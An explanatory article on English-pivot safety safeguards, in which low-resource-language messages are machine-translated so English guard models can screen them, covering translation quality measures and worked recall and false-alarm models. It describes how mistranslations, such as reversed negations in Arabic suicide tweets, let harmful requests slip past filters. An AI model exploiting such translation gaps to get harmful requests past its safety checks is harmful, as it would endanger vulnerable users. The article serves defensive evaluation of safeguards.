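# Machine translation quality as a limit on English-pivot safety for low-resource languages and dialects

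## What is an English-pivot safeguard?

An English-pivot safeguard is a safety measure for an AI system that translates text from another language into English and then checks the English for harm. In machine translation, a "pivot" is an intermediate language between two others. English is used here because most of the material for telling harmful text from harmless text is in English. Developers build these safeguards into chatbots and content moderation, mostly to cover languages for which they have no classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. The safeguard depends on the translation preserving whatever made the original harmful or harmless.

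### One message through the system

A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls an advice line and asks in Swahili, "Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?" (When is the best time to plant my beans?). Many researchers consider Swahili a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data for training. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows her question through the kind of system that five groups of organisations built for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

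A speech recogniser transcribes the question in Swahili, and a machine translation model translates it into English. A sorting module labels the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and the system fetches the forecast from an outside provider. A large language model (LLM), a program that generates text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing, then selects the relevant planting advice and writes an answer in English. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, a speech synthesiser voices it, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

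This walk-through has no safety check, and a question about beans hardly needs one. But the same line could carry a question about hurting someone with a pesticide. A developer who wanted to catch it would add a guard model, which is a classifier that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a guard model on the Singapore government's AI Guardian platform, shows the two usual positions: an input filter screens the prompt before it reaches the LLM, and an output filter screens the reply before it reaches the user. With English-only filters in both positions on the farmer's advice line, translation can enter at four points:

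1. The incoming prompt. The system translates the farmer's question so that the input filter can judge it in English.
2. The model's reasoning. The LLM works from the English translation and never sees the Swahili. In some systems the LLM produces that translation itself (self-translation).
3. The check on the reply. If the LLM answers in Swahili, the system has to translate the answer before an English output filter can judge it. If the LLM answers in English, the filter can judge the answer as it stands.
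4. The reply sent back. The system turns the English answer into Swahili. An output filter that approved the English has not seen this Swahili text, so a mistake at this point reaches the farmer unchecked.

Few systems translate at all four points, and those that translate at several may use a different translator at each. For instance, the Bengali farm-advice system in *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses one open translation model to translate questions into English and another to translate answers back into Bengali. Translation quality in one direction therefore cannot be used to predict quality in the other.

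The safeguard also has to return refusals to the user. NVIDIA's *content safety*, the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a setting that lets developers send refusals in the user's own language. The toolkit has preset messages for a list of languages that includes Hindi, Arabic and Thai, and uses English for all others. A speaker of an unlisted language can therefore have a message blocked, correctly or not, and get the explanation in English, which she may not read.

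### Pivot for checking and pivot for answering

The term "English pivot" refers to two different designs. In a pivot for checking, the safety checker receives an English translation, while the model that answers receives only the original text. In a pivot for answering, the model receives the English translation, and the system translates its reply back into the original language.

| Design | What the guard model reads | What the answering model reads | What the user receives |
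|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot for checking | English translation | Original text | The model's own reply |
| Pivot for answering | Usually the English translation, if there is a guard | English translation | A translation of the model's reply |
| No pivot | Original text | Original text | The model's own reply |

X-Guard, a content moderation system (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025), is a pivot for checking. It translates a message into English before a safety evaluator judges it. The checker can also be a person. According to a leaked document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Facebook machine-translates posts so that reviewers who read only English can decide whether they may stay up.

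Pivots for answering are common in services for farmers, such as the Embu advice line and Ulangizi, a WhatsApp chatbot in Malawi. According to Microsoft's *Opportunity International works to end farmer poverty in Malawi with Azure AI* (2025), Ulangizi translates prompts into English and answers back into Chichewa or Nyanja. These services adopted English mainly to get better answers, not for safety. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), which describes a chatbot that combines farmers' questions with readings from soil sensors, justifies the step by citing earlier findings that multilingual LLMs often reason more reliably in English. If a developer later adds an English guard model, it has to rely on a translation step that was chosen mainly to improve answers.

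A translation error affects the two designs differently. Collis and colleagues found that two of the best available translation systems for Hindi sometimes translate a spelling of the word for paddy, the rice crop, as "money". In a pivot for answering, a farmer who asks about paddy then gets advice about money. In a pivot for checking, the guard model receives a harmless question about money and lets it through. The answering model receives the original Hindi and may well answer about paddy, in which case the farmer would never learn of the mistake.

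If the mistranslated word is the one that made the request dangerous, the pivot for checking is the riskier design. The guard model receives a harmless sentence, while the answering model receives the dangerous one and has only its own training to keep it from complying. In the pivot for answering, both models receive the same harmless English, so the answering model has no dangerous request to comply with. It can still give a wrong answer, which is also a hazard for someone asking about doses or chemicals. Measurements from one design therefore don't automatically apply to the other.

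### Why English

The reason is largely that most safety datasets are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving LLM safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of them covers 106 languages, but by automatic translation from English; the other 143 datasets cover 31 languages in total. Research is similarly skewed towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much work as English.

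Besides labels, a guard model needs a policy, which is a list of the kinds of content that count as harmful. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out that the usual lists grew out of Western regulation. They add that developers do most LLM safety training on English data, although the models have already learned many languages from general text. A model can therefore be fluent in a language but have had very little training in that language on what to refuse.

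The main attraction of translating at the moment of use, according to *T3L* (2023), a paper on classifying text across languages, is that the same English classifier serves every language the translator can handle. When a company changes its policy on self-harm, for example, it retrains one classifier, and the change applies to every language at once. The alternative is to find or commission labelled examples in each language. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, a study of toxicity detection, note that no such examples exist for many languages, especially low-resource ones. For these languages, the realistic alternative to the pivot is often a classifier trained on other kinds of text or other languages, or no classifier at all.

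### Translating the input or translating the training data

This choice predates chatbots. Researchers who wanted to classify text in a language without labelled data have long had two ways to use machine translation. In translate-test, they translate each input into English when it arrives and run an English classifier on it. In translate-train, they translate the English training data into the other language beforehand and train a classifier on the result. Multilingual models later added zero-shot transfer, which needs no translation. The developer trains a multilingual model on labelled English examples and relies on it to perform the same task in the other languages the model covers.

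In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) describe where these methods can lose accuracy. In translate-test, all of the loss from crossing languages comes from the translation. Some of it occurs because translation introduces errors or removes surface features that the classifier could have used. The rest comes from a mismatch in style, because the classifier learned from English written by people, and machine-translated English reads differently even when no information is missing. In zero-shot transfer, the loss comes from the multilingual model, which may represent English less well than an English-only model would, represent the other language even less well, and fail to align the two.

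Translate-train reverses the mismatch in style, since the classifier learns from machine-translated text and then judges what people actually wrote. Bell and colleagues observe that insults and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language. A training set translated from English will therefore lack those that exist only in Tamil or Amharic, no matter how good the translation is.

Bell and colleagues use the term "translate-classify" for a pipeline that translates text into English and then applies an English classifier, which is translate-test applied to safety. The main alternatives today are multilingual guard models that classify the original text, such as the one in *PolyGuard* (2025), which labels both prompts and replies in 17 languages. But many of these guards are translate-train systems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the claimed coverage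 of guard models now reaches as many as 119 languages and that their multilingual training data rely substantially on machine translation of English safety data. For *IndicGuard* (2026), the developers used Google Translate to translate English prompts into ten South Asian languages, filtered the output for quality and kept the safety labels from the source datasets. Comparing a pivot with a guard that classifies the original text therefore often means comparing translation at the time of use with translation before training. Translation errors in a pivot affect individual messages as they arrive, whereas in a translate-train guard they are already part of what the classifier learned.

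### Languages, varieties and measures

A language is "low-resource" when little data is available for it, even if it has many speakers. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, though it has about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three shortages that the term tends to blur: too little text to train on, too few tests designed for the language, and too few institutions and annotators to produce either. A language can have one of these shortages without the others, which helps explain why researchers apply the label differently. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), an interview study of people who build moderation tools, treats Swahili as low-resource. Collis and colleagues found service in Swahili relatively straightforward and reserved the term for languages such as Gikuyu and Bhojpuri.

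A dialect is a variety of a language that differs from its written standard, as Levantine Arabic differs from the Arabic of newspapers. A dialect can be short of data even when its standard language has plenty. Code-switching, also called code-mixing, means using two or more languages in one message or sentence. Many people also write romanised text, which uses Latin letters for a language whose standard script is different. People commonly write in all these ways on their phones, but a translation system trained on edited prose in one language and one script may have had few examples of such writing.

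Studies of guard models often report recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, which is the score above which the guard flags an item. Suppose a guard scores five messages for harmfulness between 0 and 1. The three harmful ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the two harmless ones get 0.5 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the guard flags two of the three harmful messages (67% recall) and one of the two harmless ones (a 50% false-alarm rate). With a threshold of 0.2, it flags all three harmful messages at the same false-alarm rate.

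The AUC, short for "area under the curve", removes the threshold from the comparison. If R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, and the threshold slides from the strictest to the most lenient setting, the AUC is the area under the curve of R against F:

AUC = ∫₀¹ R dF

This area equals the probability that the guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one (a tie counts as half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five messages make six harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

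The AUC can miss a drop in scores caused by translation. Suppose translation softens the wording and halves every score. The AUC stays the same because the order of the messages does not change. But a guard that still flags only scores above 0.4 now catches just one of the three harmful messages, because 0.9 has become 0.45 and the other two scores have fallen well below 0.4. A guard with a threshold set on English text can therefore miss most of the harmful messages in a language even when the AUC for that language is respectable.

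Translators and classifiers both learn from text, so a language with little text is likely to lack good translation as well as safety labels. The 22 experts whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed about Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua named outdated machine translation among their technical problems. The developers with the most reason to rely on an English-pivot safeguard may therefore be working in the languages where translation is worst. Whether a pivot for checking still protects users in these languages depends on whether recall stays high and false alarms stay low as translations get worse. A pivot for answering must also produce a reply that is still safe once it is translated back into the user's language.

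## How well do machines translate low-resource languages today?

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) estimates that machines can translate a little over 400 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages into English well enough to convey the core meaning of most sentences. The paper, by researchers at Meta, presents a family of translation models for more than 1,600 languages. Before that, the usual point of comparison was No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a 2022 Meta project whose model, NLLB-200, translates about 200 languages.

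The figure of 1,600 languages is a weak guide to translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues claim "non-trivial" performance when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. For translation out of English, "non-trivial" means little more than scoring above a near-random level, which the other models they tested fall to after 300 to 400 languages.

Counting languages understates how many people machine translation reaches, because a few languages have most of the speakers. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of people speak one of the 200 most used languages as a first or second language. But a safeguard has to handle the language people write in, which may well be the one they speak at home.

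### Where the figure of 400 comes from

The estimate uses a scale on which people rate translations from 1 to 5, where 5 is perfect, 4 is really good, and 2 means that crucial information is missing or wrong. Alastruey and colleagues count a language as "passable" if its average rating is above 2.5, and they set the threshold for "good" at 3.5.

The team could not hire raters for more than 1,500 languages, so they predicted the ratings with MetricX, a program that scores translations automatically. Using sentences that had both a MetricX score and a human rating, they fitted a curve that predicts the rating from the score. They then translated Bible passages from 1,560 languages into English, scored the translations against an English Bible, and used the curve to predict the average human rating for each language.

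OMT-LLaMA, the largest of the new models, passed the 2.5 mark for 440 languages. OMT-NLLB, a smaller model in the same family, passed it for 416, and NLLB-200 for 221. All three models reached the 3.5 mark for about 130 languages. The progress since NLLB-200 has therefore mostly made useless translations passable, and hardly any more languages now have good ones.

Even 440 is probably too high. The team trained on other parts of the Bible and tested on the Gospel of John, so the test text resembled the training text, and they acknowledge that some of it may have leaked into training. The pass mark also applies to a language's average score. If half the sentences score 4 and half score 1, the average is 2.5, but a guard model would get good English half of the time and useless English the other half. The paper describes its models as "close to solving" the understanding of the 1,600 languages,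 which is hard to reconcile with fewer than a third of the tested languages being passable.

### What a translation score measures

Most published results rely on automatic scores. The simplest in common use, chrF++, compares a machine translation with a reference, which is a translation made by a person. It counts the short strings of text that the two have in common. P is the share of the machine translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the machine translation. Both are averages over strings of one to six characters and of one to two words. The score runs from 0 to 100:

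chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Alastruey and colleagues found a system that translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger." Suppose the reference is "One of the cucumbers grew bigger." The formula gives the wrong translation almost twice the score of a correct one that happens to use other words:

| Machine translation | P | R | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the tomatoes grew bigger. (wrong vegetable) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 64 |
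| One cucumber got larger. (correct) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 33 |

Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are designed to avoid this. They are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give a translation, using the source sentence, the reference or both. They tolerate paraphrase better than chrF++, but they also penalised the tomato sentence too little, given that it deserves a 2 out of 5 under the rating guidelines. Alastruey and colleagues saw this often in Swedish, which has plenty of data. When only the key word was wrong, the metrics scored the sentence much too high because almost everything else was right.

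The metrics get less reliable as data gets scarcer. The team measured how closely each metric's ranking of translations matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For translation from lower-resource into high-resource languages, the best versions of MetricX and xCOMET (a variant of COMET) reached about 0.55, and chrF++ reached 0.43. For translation from high-resource into lower-resource languages, all three were between 0.42 and 0.47. The metrics often failed to detect when a translation was in the wrong language, so the team had to multiply their scores by the output of a separate language identifier.

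A translator with a good average score can still fail as part of a safeguard, because one word can decide whether a message is harmful. If it mistakes the name of a poison for the name of a vegetable but gets every other word right, it will still score well. Some metrics predict quality without a reference translation, and developers could use them to catch bad translations as they happen, but that is a separate question from how well a system does on a test set.

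### Reading a language and writing it

Translation quality depends heavily on how much translated text exists for training. Alastruey and colleagues sort languages into five levels by the number of parallel documents, mostly single sentences paired with a translation. They set the boundaries where they saw quality change, at about one million pairs and at about 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. The table gives OMT-LLaMA's chrF++ scores at each level on BOUQuET, a test set that the team had people write from scratch.

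| Resource level | Sentence pairs | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Zero | Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

The pattern has exceptions. Some languages with almost no pairs translate well, apparently because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. A few languages with over a million pairs translate badly, which the team attributes to poor or narrow data, rare scripts, or mislabelling, as when text in an Arabic dialect is labelled only as Arabic.

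Resemblance between languages also helps explain why models can translate from many languages that they can't write. Someone who knows Spanish can get the gist of a newspaper in Galician, a close relative, from shared words, names and context, but couldn't write an article in it. A model translating into English can likewise work from a partial grasp of the source, and its output is in the language it handles best. When translating out of English, it has to supply every word form and spelling itself. When it lacks them, it often writes in a different language instead, a tendency that Alastruey and colleagues report in all the models they tested.

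The table's two columns are not strictly comparable, because a chrF++ score doesn't mean quite the same thing for English text as for, say, Quechua text. Human ratings are better evidence. OMT-LLaMA's strongest rivals averaged 2.69 out of 5 when translating from lower-resource into higher-resource languages, but only 1.61 in the other direction. OMT-LLaMA had a smaller gap, averaging 3.26 and 2.99. These ratings cover 33 language pairs, which differ between the two directions and don't all include English, but the rivals' gap of more than a point is too large to dismiss.

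This asymmetry makes the English pivot better suited to checking than to answering. A checker only needs the prompt or the model's reply translated into English, which is the easier direction. Answering through the pivot also requires translating the reply back into the user's language. With an average of 1.61, a careful English answer could easily become nonsense or lose its warning in that step, after the output filter has approved it. A person can translate a fixed refusal in advance, but advice to someone in a crisis depends on what they wrote, so the machine has to translate it on the spot.

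Such advice is also awkward to translate because it addresses the reader directly. The English "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing a man or a woman, one person or several, or a friend or a stranger, but many languages require such distinctions. For this reason, Alastruey and colleagues gave their human translators notes on the setting and tone of each passage. A translation model that receives only the English reply lacks this information and may use the wrong form.

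Improving a translator in one direction can make it worse in the other. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a version of OMT-LLaMA on sentence pairs for 25 difficult languages. For the five with mid-level resources, the chrF++ score out of English rose from 43.0 to 47.5, but the score into English fell from 48.4 to 42.7. They suspect the drop came from training on the same English sentences repeatedly, paired with different languages. When they instead gave the original model similar translated examples along with each sentence, the score into English rose to 54.0. Developers who translate text into English for safety checks should therefore be wary of a fine-tuned translator whose published gains are all out of English.

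### General language models and dedicated translators

A few years ago, the advice for low-resource languages was to use a dedicated translation model. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Ghanaian languages, cites an early test in which ChatGPT outperformed NLLB, one such model, on 47% of high-resource languages but only 6% of low-resource ones. GPT-4 later beat NLLB in about 41% of translation directions.

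Newer models from the large laboratories have probably overtaken NLLB-200. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) needed to translate English questions and answers for a dataset in 174 languages and scripts, so they compared nine general models with NLLB-200 in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. Another model, GPT-5.4, picked the better translation in each pair, with the systems' names hidden. GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8% of the comparisons on average. It also scored higher for meaning, fluency, and names and numbers in every language judged, including Wolof, Quechua and Yoruba.

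There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The judging covered only 40 languages, and some of them, such as Greek and Amharic, are not among the dataset's 174. The judge was a language model from the same company as the winner, and it had to assess languages in which such models may be weak. All the translations were from English, so they don't directly show how well GPT-5.2-chat would translate a prompt into English for a guard model. Skow and colleagues also point out that a translation can beat NLLB-200's without being good.

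*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, avoided relying on judges that are weak in the language being tested. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three language models compared the result with the original, so the judges only had to read English. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average scores agreed closely with those of three professional linguists. The test covered 53 general models, released up to June 2026, and 29 languages, with scores from 0 (the meaning is lost) to 1 (the meaning is fully preserved).

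On the harder half of the sentences, the average score across models was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores closely followed each language's share of the web text in Common Crawl, a large public archive often used for training data. Maltese, the main exception, scored about 0.74 despite having hardly any web text. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the translated material and investment that come with being an official EU language.

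The gap between high- and low-resource languages is narrowing. Between the oldest and newest models in the test, the average score for the ten languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the low-resource group, which is still below an average model's score in German. Round-trip scores can't show whether errors arose in translating into English or out of it. Since writing in a low-resource language is harder than reading it, translation into English is probably better than the low scores suggest.

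Averages across language models also hide large differences between them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 points on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 79.0 and 27.8, and the small Nemotron-3-Nano scored 8.3 on the low-resource languages.

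A safeguard has to translate every message, so developers have a reason to choose a small, cheap model. Small dedicated translation models still do well. In tests by Alastruey and colleagues, the version of OMT-LLaMA with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 33.5 chrF++ on BOUQuET, slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, a general model. NLLB-200, with three billion parameters, averaged 34.6, level with GPT-OSS-120B. The team compared their models only with open ones, so the tests don't show whether OMT-LLaMA beats the best commercial models.

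### Scripture and everyday messages

All of these tests use fairly tidy text: Bible verses, questions about invented authors, and sentences composed by linguists. The messages that safeguards are meant to catch, such as threats to a former partner, attempts to find drugs or hints of suicide, are rarely this tidy and often contain slang, abbreviations and half-finished sentences.

For the languages with the least data, the training text is very different from colloquial writing. Alastruey and colleagues used several collections of human translations. The Bible covers about 1,600 languages, dictionary entries cover about 1,000, and the other collections cover 500 or fewer. The researchers note that large multilingual collections generally contain too much formal and religious writing and too little colloquial writing.

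The Bible contains many accounts of killing and despair, but they are in old-fashioned prose and mostly in the third person. It also has no words for pistols, painkillers or group chats. A threat typed on a phone is more likely to use "I" and "you" and a recent expression. A model that learned a language's word for "slay" from scripture may not have learned what teenagers say instead.

Alastruey and colleagues think biblical text may be acceptable for teaching a model to read a language, and worry more that a model trained on it would write unnaturally. Reading is also a problem for a safeguard, because the language it has to read is not biblical. Translations can also lose tone without affecting the automatic scores. In one of their examples, the Swedish translation of a message beginning "Sorry man" left out "man", which made it less informal. Human raters marked it very low, while the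 automatic metrics scored it much higher than the team expected.

Even the strongest group of models also has trouble with indirect language. Burkert and colleagues found that simple control sentences kept their meaning fairly well after round-trip translation, scoring 0.79 on average, while sentences with unstated meaning scored 0.62 and those that relied on irony, hedging or hints scored 0.63. Models also tended to omit who did what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". Veiled threats and talk of self-harm often depend on hints, and a report of violence needs to make clear who did what to whom. The test sentences were originally in clean standard English, so real messages would probably lose more of their meaning.

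Developers can broaden the training text. The Meta team commissioned new translations for 108 extremely low-resource languages, choosing material from a wider range of subjects and styles, and large general models learn from web pages that include plenty of informal writing. But evidence is lacking that this improves the translation of harmful messages. Alastruey and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to check translations in 207 languages, and it flagged fewer than 1.5% for toxicity that the translation had added. However, the sentences they translated were harmless. They did not test for toxicity that disappears in translation, which is the greater danger for an English-pivot safeguard, because in their experience users of machine translation mind added toxicity more.

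## How does a translation error become a safety error?

A translation error becomes a safety error when it changes what the safeguard does. The safeguard may let a harmful message through, block a harmless one, or give the wrong response to someone asking for help. Most translation errors have no such effect. For example, if a translation changes "tomatoes" to "cucumbers" in a harmless sentence, a guard model will still pass it.

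Some of the clearest examples of translation errors that matter are in Arabic tweets about mental health. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) used Google Translate to put about 20,000 tweets into English. Other researchers had already labelled the tweets for depression and suicidal thoughts. They then ran the English through a classifier that they had trained on about 150,000 Reddit posts. Among the tweets that the human labels marked as depressed or suicidal but the classifier marked as unrelated to mental health, they found about 2,200 mistranslations. They judged about 800 of these critical, meaning that the English was fluent but departed dangerously from what the person had written.

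The 800 tweets are real messages from people in distress, and they show several ways a translation can hide that distress. They don't show how often Google Translate fails, because the team looked only at cases where the classifier disagreed with the human label. The team also didn't report running the classifier on corrected translations, so the classifier might have missed some of these tweets even if they had been translated correctly.

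### What a mistranslation does to the verdict

Mistranslating a single word can remove a harmful meaning. Arabic speakers sometimes use a word for "no" to add emphasis, but Google Translate treated it as a negation, so "I really want to commit suicide" became "I really don't want to commit suicide". Saadany and colleagues found the same reversal in every tweet that used the word this way. A guard model that reads the English has no sign that the meaning was reversed.

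In other tweets, the translation still mentions harm but attributes it to someone else. Google Translate consistently rendered the Gulf Arabic verb for "want" as "father", which turned "I want to commit suicide" into "my father committed suicide". A guard may still flag this if it reacts to any mention of suicide, but it probably won't if it distinguishes people at risk from people describing a death.

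A translator can also add harm. Google Translate turned "I want to die and be released" into "I want to die and kill you", which made a person who needed help appear to be threatening someone. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced NLLB-200, traces added toxicity either to a wrong word choice for something in the source or to a made-up word that corresponds to nothing there.

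Hallucination and omission are two well-studied translation faults that can either hide harm or add it. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as a translation containing information completely unrelated to the input, and an omission as a translation that leaves out some of the input. If a translator drops "with a knife" from "I'll be waiting outside your school with a knife", the guard receives a sentence that a parent might send. But an omission can leave enough for a correct verdict. In one of the Arabic tweets, Google Translate dropped the phrase for "I wish" from "I wish to kill myself". Saadany and colleagues worry that the remaining "I kill myself" could describe someone who works too hard, though many guards would probably flag it.

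Omissions made up only 7% of the critical errors. Given an unfamiliar word, the translator was more likely to insert a wrong phrase than to leave a gap. This is a problem for a safeguard because an invented phrase can read naturally, while a gap may at least make the English look odd. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) reports that earlier research put the rate of hallucinations at 0.2% to 2%, but adds that those studies used noisy or scarce data or weaker models.

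Newer translation systems still add claims that are not in the original. In January 2026, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi thanked the president of the Maldives in Dhivehi, the country's language, for his Republic Day wishes. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* reported that Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, displayed an English translation saying that the Maldivian government had taken part in "anti-India campaigns". X soon showed a corrected translation, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM Modi Reply to Maldives President* (2026). If a guard model had checked the first translation, its verdict would have been meaningless either way, because the accusation was not in Modi's message.

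Errors can begin before translation, because a pipeline that accepts many languages usually has to identify the language of a message first. If it mistakes the language for a related one, the translator may mistranslate words that are spelled the same in both. It may also mistake the language for English and skip translation altogether. For example, "Gift" is German for "poison", but if the system took a one-word German reply for English, the guard would treat it as the English word for a present. Misidentification is more likely with short messages, which contain little evidence of their language, and with languages the system wasn't trained to identify.

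Literal translation causes errors when the intended meaning isn't the literal one. In another post, Modi praised a pilot named Smit Machchhar, whose surname resembles the Hindi word for mosquito, and Grok called him "Captain Mosquito Smith", as Free Press Journal's *Flydubai Flight FZ1073 Stabbing* reported. That mistake was only embarrassing, but a translator that renders a euphemism for killing literally will make it sound innocent, much as "I'll take him out" could become an offer of dinner in another language. Literal translation also makes a harmless idiom sound threatening when the idiom contains a violent word.

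When a slur has no English counterpart, the translator may copy it, in which case the verdict depends on whether the guard has learned the word, or replace it with a neutral term for the same group, which removes the insult. Hostility that depends on context is harder to preserve. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) tested translation from Singapore's colloquial English into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It found that a prompt designed to preserve toxicity kept more of it, but names implicit toxicity as a remaining difficulty.

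Mistranslating a name or number can matter as much as mistranslating an offensive word. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tests whether language models can spot critical errors in five categories: toxicity, health and safety risks, names, numbers, and reversed or altered sentiment. If a system translates "forty tablets" as "four tablets", a question about an overdose becomes a question about an ordinary dose, even though no offensive word was lost.

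### How much recall does a bad translation cost?

A simple model shows how these errors affect a guard's recall. Let q be the chance that the translation of a harmful message keeps its harmful meaning. Let r be the guard's recall on faithful English translations, and f the share of messages it flags when the harm has vanished. The guard can flag a harmful message in two ways: the harm survives and the guard catches it, or the harm vanishes and the guard flags the message anyway. Adding the two gives

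recall through the pivot = qr + (1 − q)f

The figures below are illustrative, with r = 0.95 and f = 0.05.

| Chance that the harm survives (q) | Recall through the pivot | Missed per 1,000 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 59 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 140 |
| 0.60 | 0.590 | 410 |

With these values, each percentage point drop in q lowers recall by 0.9 points. A better guard hardly helps, because even a perfect one, with r = 1 and f = 0, has a recall of only 0.60 when q is 0.60. The developer could lower the threshold so that the guard flags more of everything. If that raised r to 0.99 and f to 0.20, recall would rise to 0.67, but the guard would also flag about a fifth of harmless messages.

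It is hard to tell how large q is for real languages. Alastruey and colleagues set their "passable" mark at keeping the core meaning in most sentences, which loosely suggests a q above 0.5, so 0.60 isn't far-fetched. Slang may do worse than the Bible passages they tested, but harmful messages may do better, because a translation can lose most of a sentence and still keep the word "kill". Safety benchmarks machine-translated from English can't show how large q is, because translating them may have already removed the harm from some prompts.

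The model leaves out translations that only soften the harm, and it takes r as given, although a guard may do worse on machine-translated English. Both simplifications make the model too optimistic if the developer measured r on ordinary English. But f may be well above the guard's usual false-alarm rate, because what remains of a harmful message often still sounds alarming, as "my father committed suicide" does.

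A bigger omission is that q is an average, while translation errors are systematic. Google Translate consistently mistranslated the Gulf Arabic word for "want" in tweets. Even if a language's overall q is 0.90, q may be close to zero for a person who usually asks for help using such a word, and sending the message again won't change that.

### False alarms

Harmless messages follow the same arithmetic in reverse. Let p be the chance that translation puts a harmful meaning into a harmless message, and assume that the guard flags added harm as reliably as real harm:

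false-alarm rate through the pivot = pr + (1 − p)f

With the same illustrative r and f, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.050 to 0.059 when p is 0.01, and to 0.140 when p is 0.10.

Some evidence on p comes from the toxicity test by Alastruey and colleagues, in which 0.25% of translations into English by Gemma 3, a general model from Google, were flagged for added toxicity, compared with 1.10% for NLLB-200. These are averages over tidy sentences in many languages, so p could be higher for slang or for the languages these models translate worst.

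An increase of 0.9 points in the false-alarm rate matters because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. With perfect translation, the guard would wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. With a p of 0.01, it would wrongly flag 584, which is 89 more. If translation also lost the meaning of 1% of the harmful messages, the guard would miss about one more of them. At equal error rates, translations that add harm therefore cause nearly a hundred times as many wrong verdicts as translations that remove it. The one missed message may still be the worse mistake if it is a credible threat, but a developer who counts only user complaints will hear mostly about false alarms.

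### The same error in checking and in answering

Lost harm is riskier in a pivot for checking, where the answering model still reads the original, and the recall formula can show by how much. For a dangerous answer in that design, three things have to happen: the guard misses the request, the answering model understands the original, and the model complies. In a pivot for answering, the model receives a dangerous request only if the translation preserved the danger and the guard then missed it. If m is the chance that the model understands the original and c the chance that it complies with a dangerous request it understands, the chances of a harmful answer are

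checking: (1 − recall through the pivot) × m × c

answering: q(1 − r) × c

The second formula assumes that the model understands English perfectly and that a request that loses its harmful meaning in translation gets a harmless answer. With illustrative values of m = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the two designs compare as follows.

| Design | Harmful answers per 1,000 dangerous requests, q = 0.99 | Same, q = 0.60 |
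|---|---|---|
| Pivot for checking | 16 | 111 |
| Pivot for answering | 15 | 9 |

With good translation, the two designs are about equally safe. With poor translation, the pivot for checking produces about seven times as many harmful answers as it does with good translation. The pivot for answering produces fewer, but only because it can no longer interpret 40% of the harmful requests, and presumably many harmless ones too.

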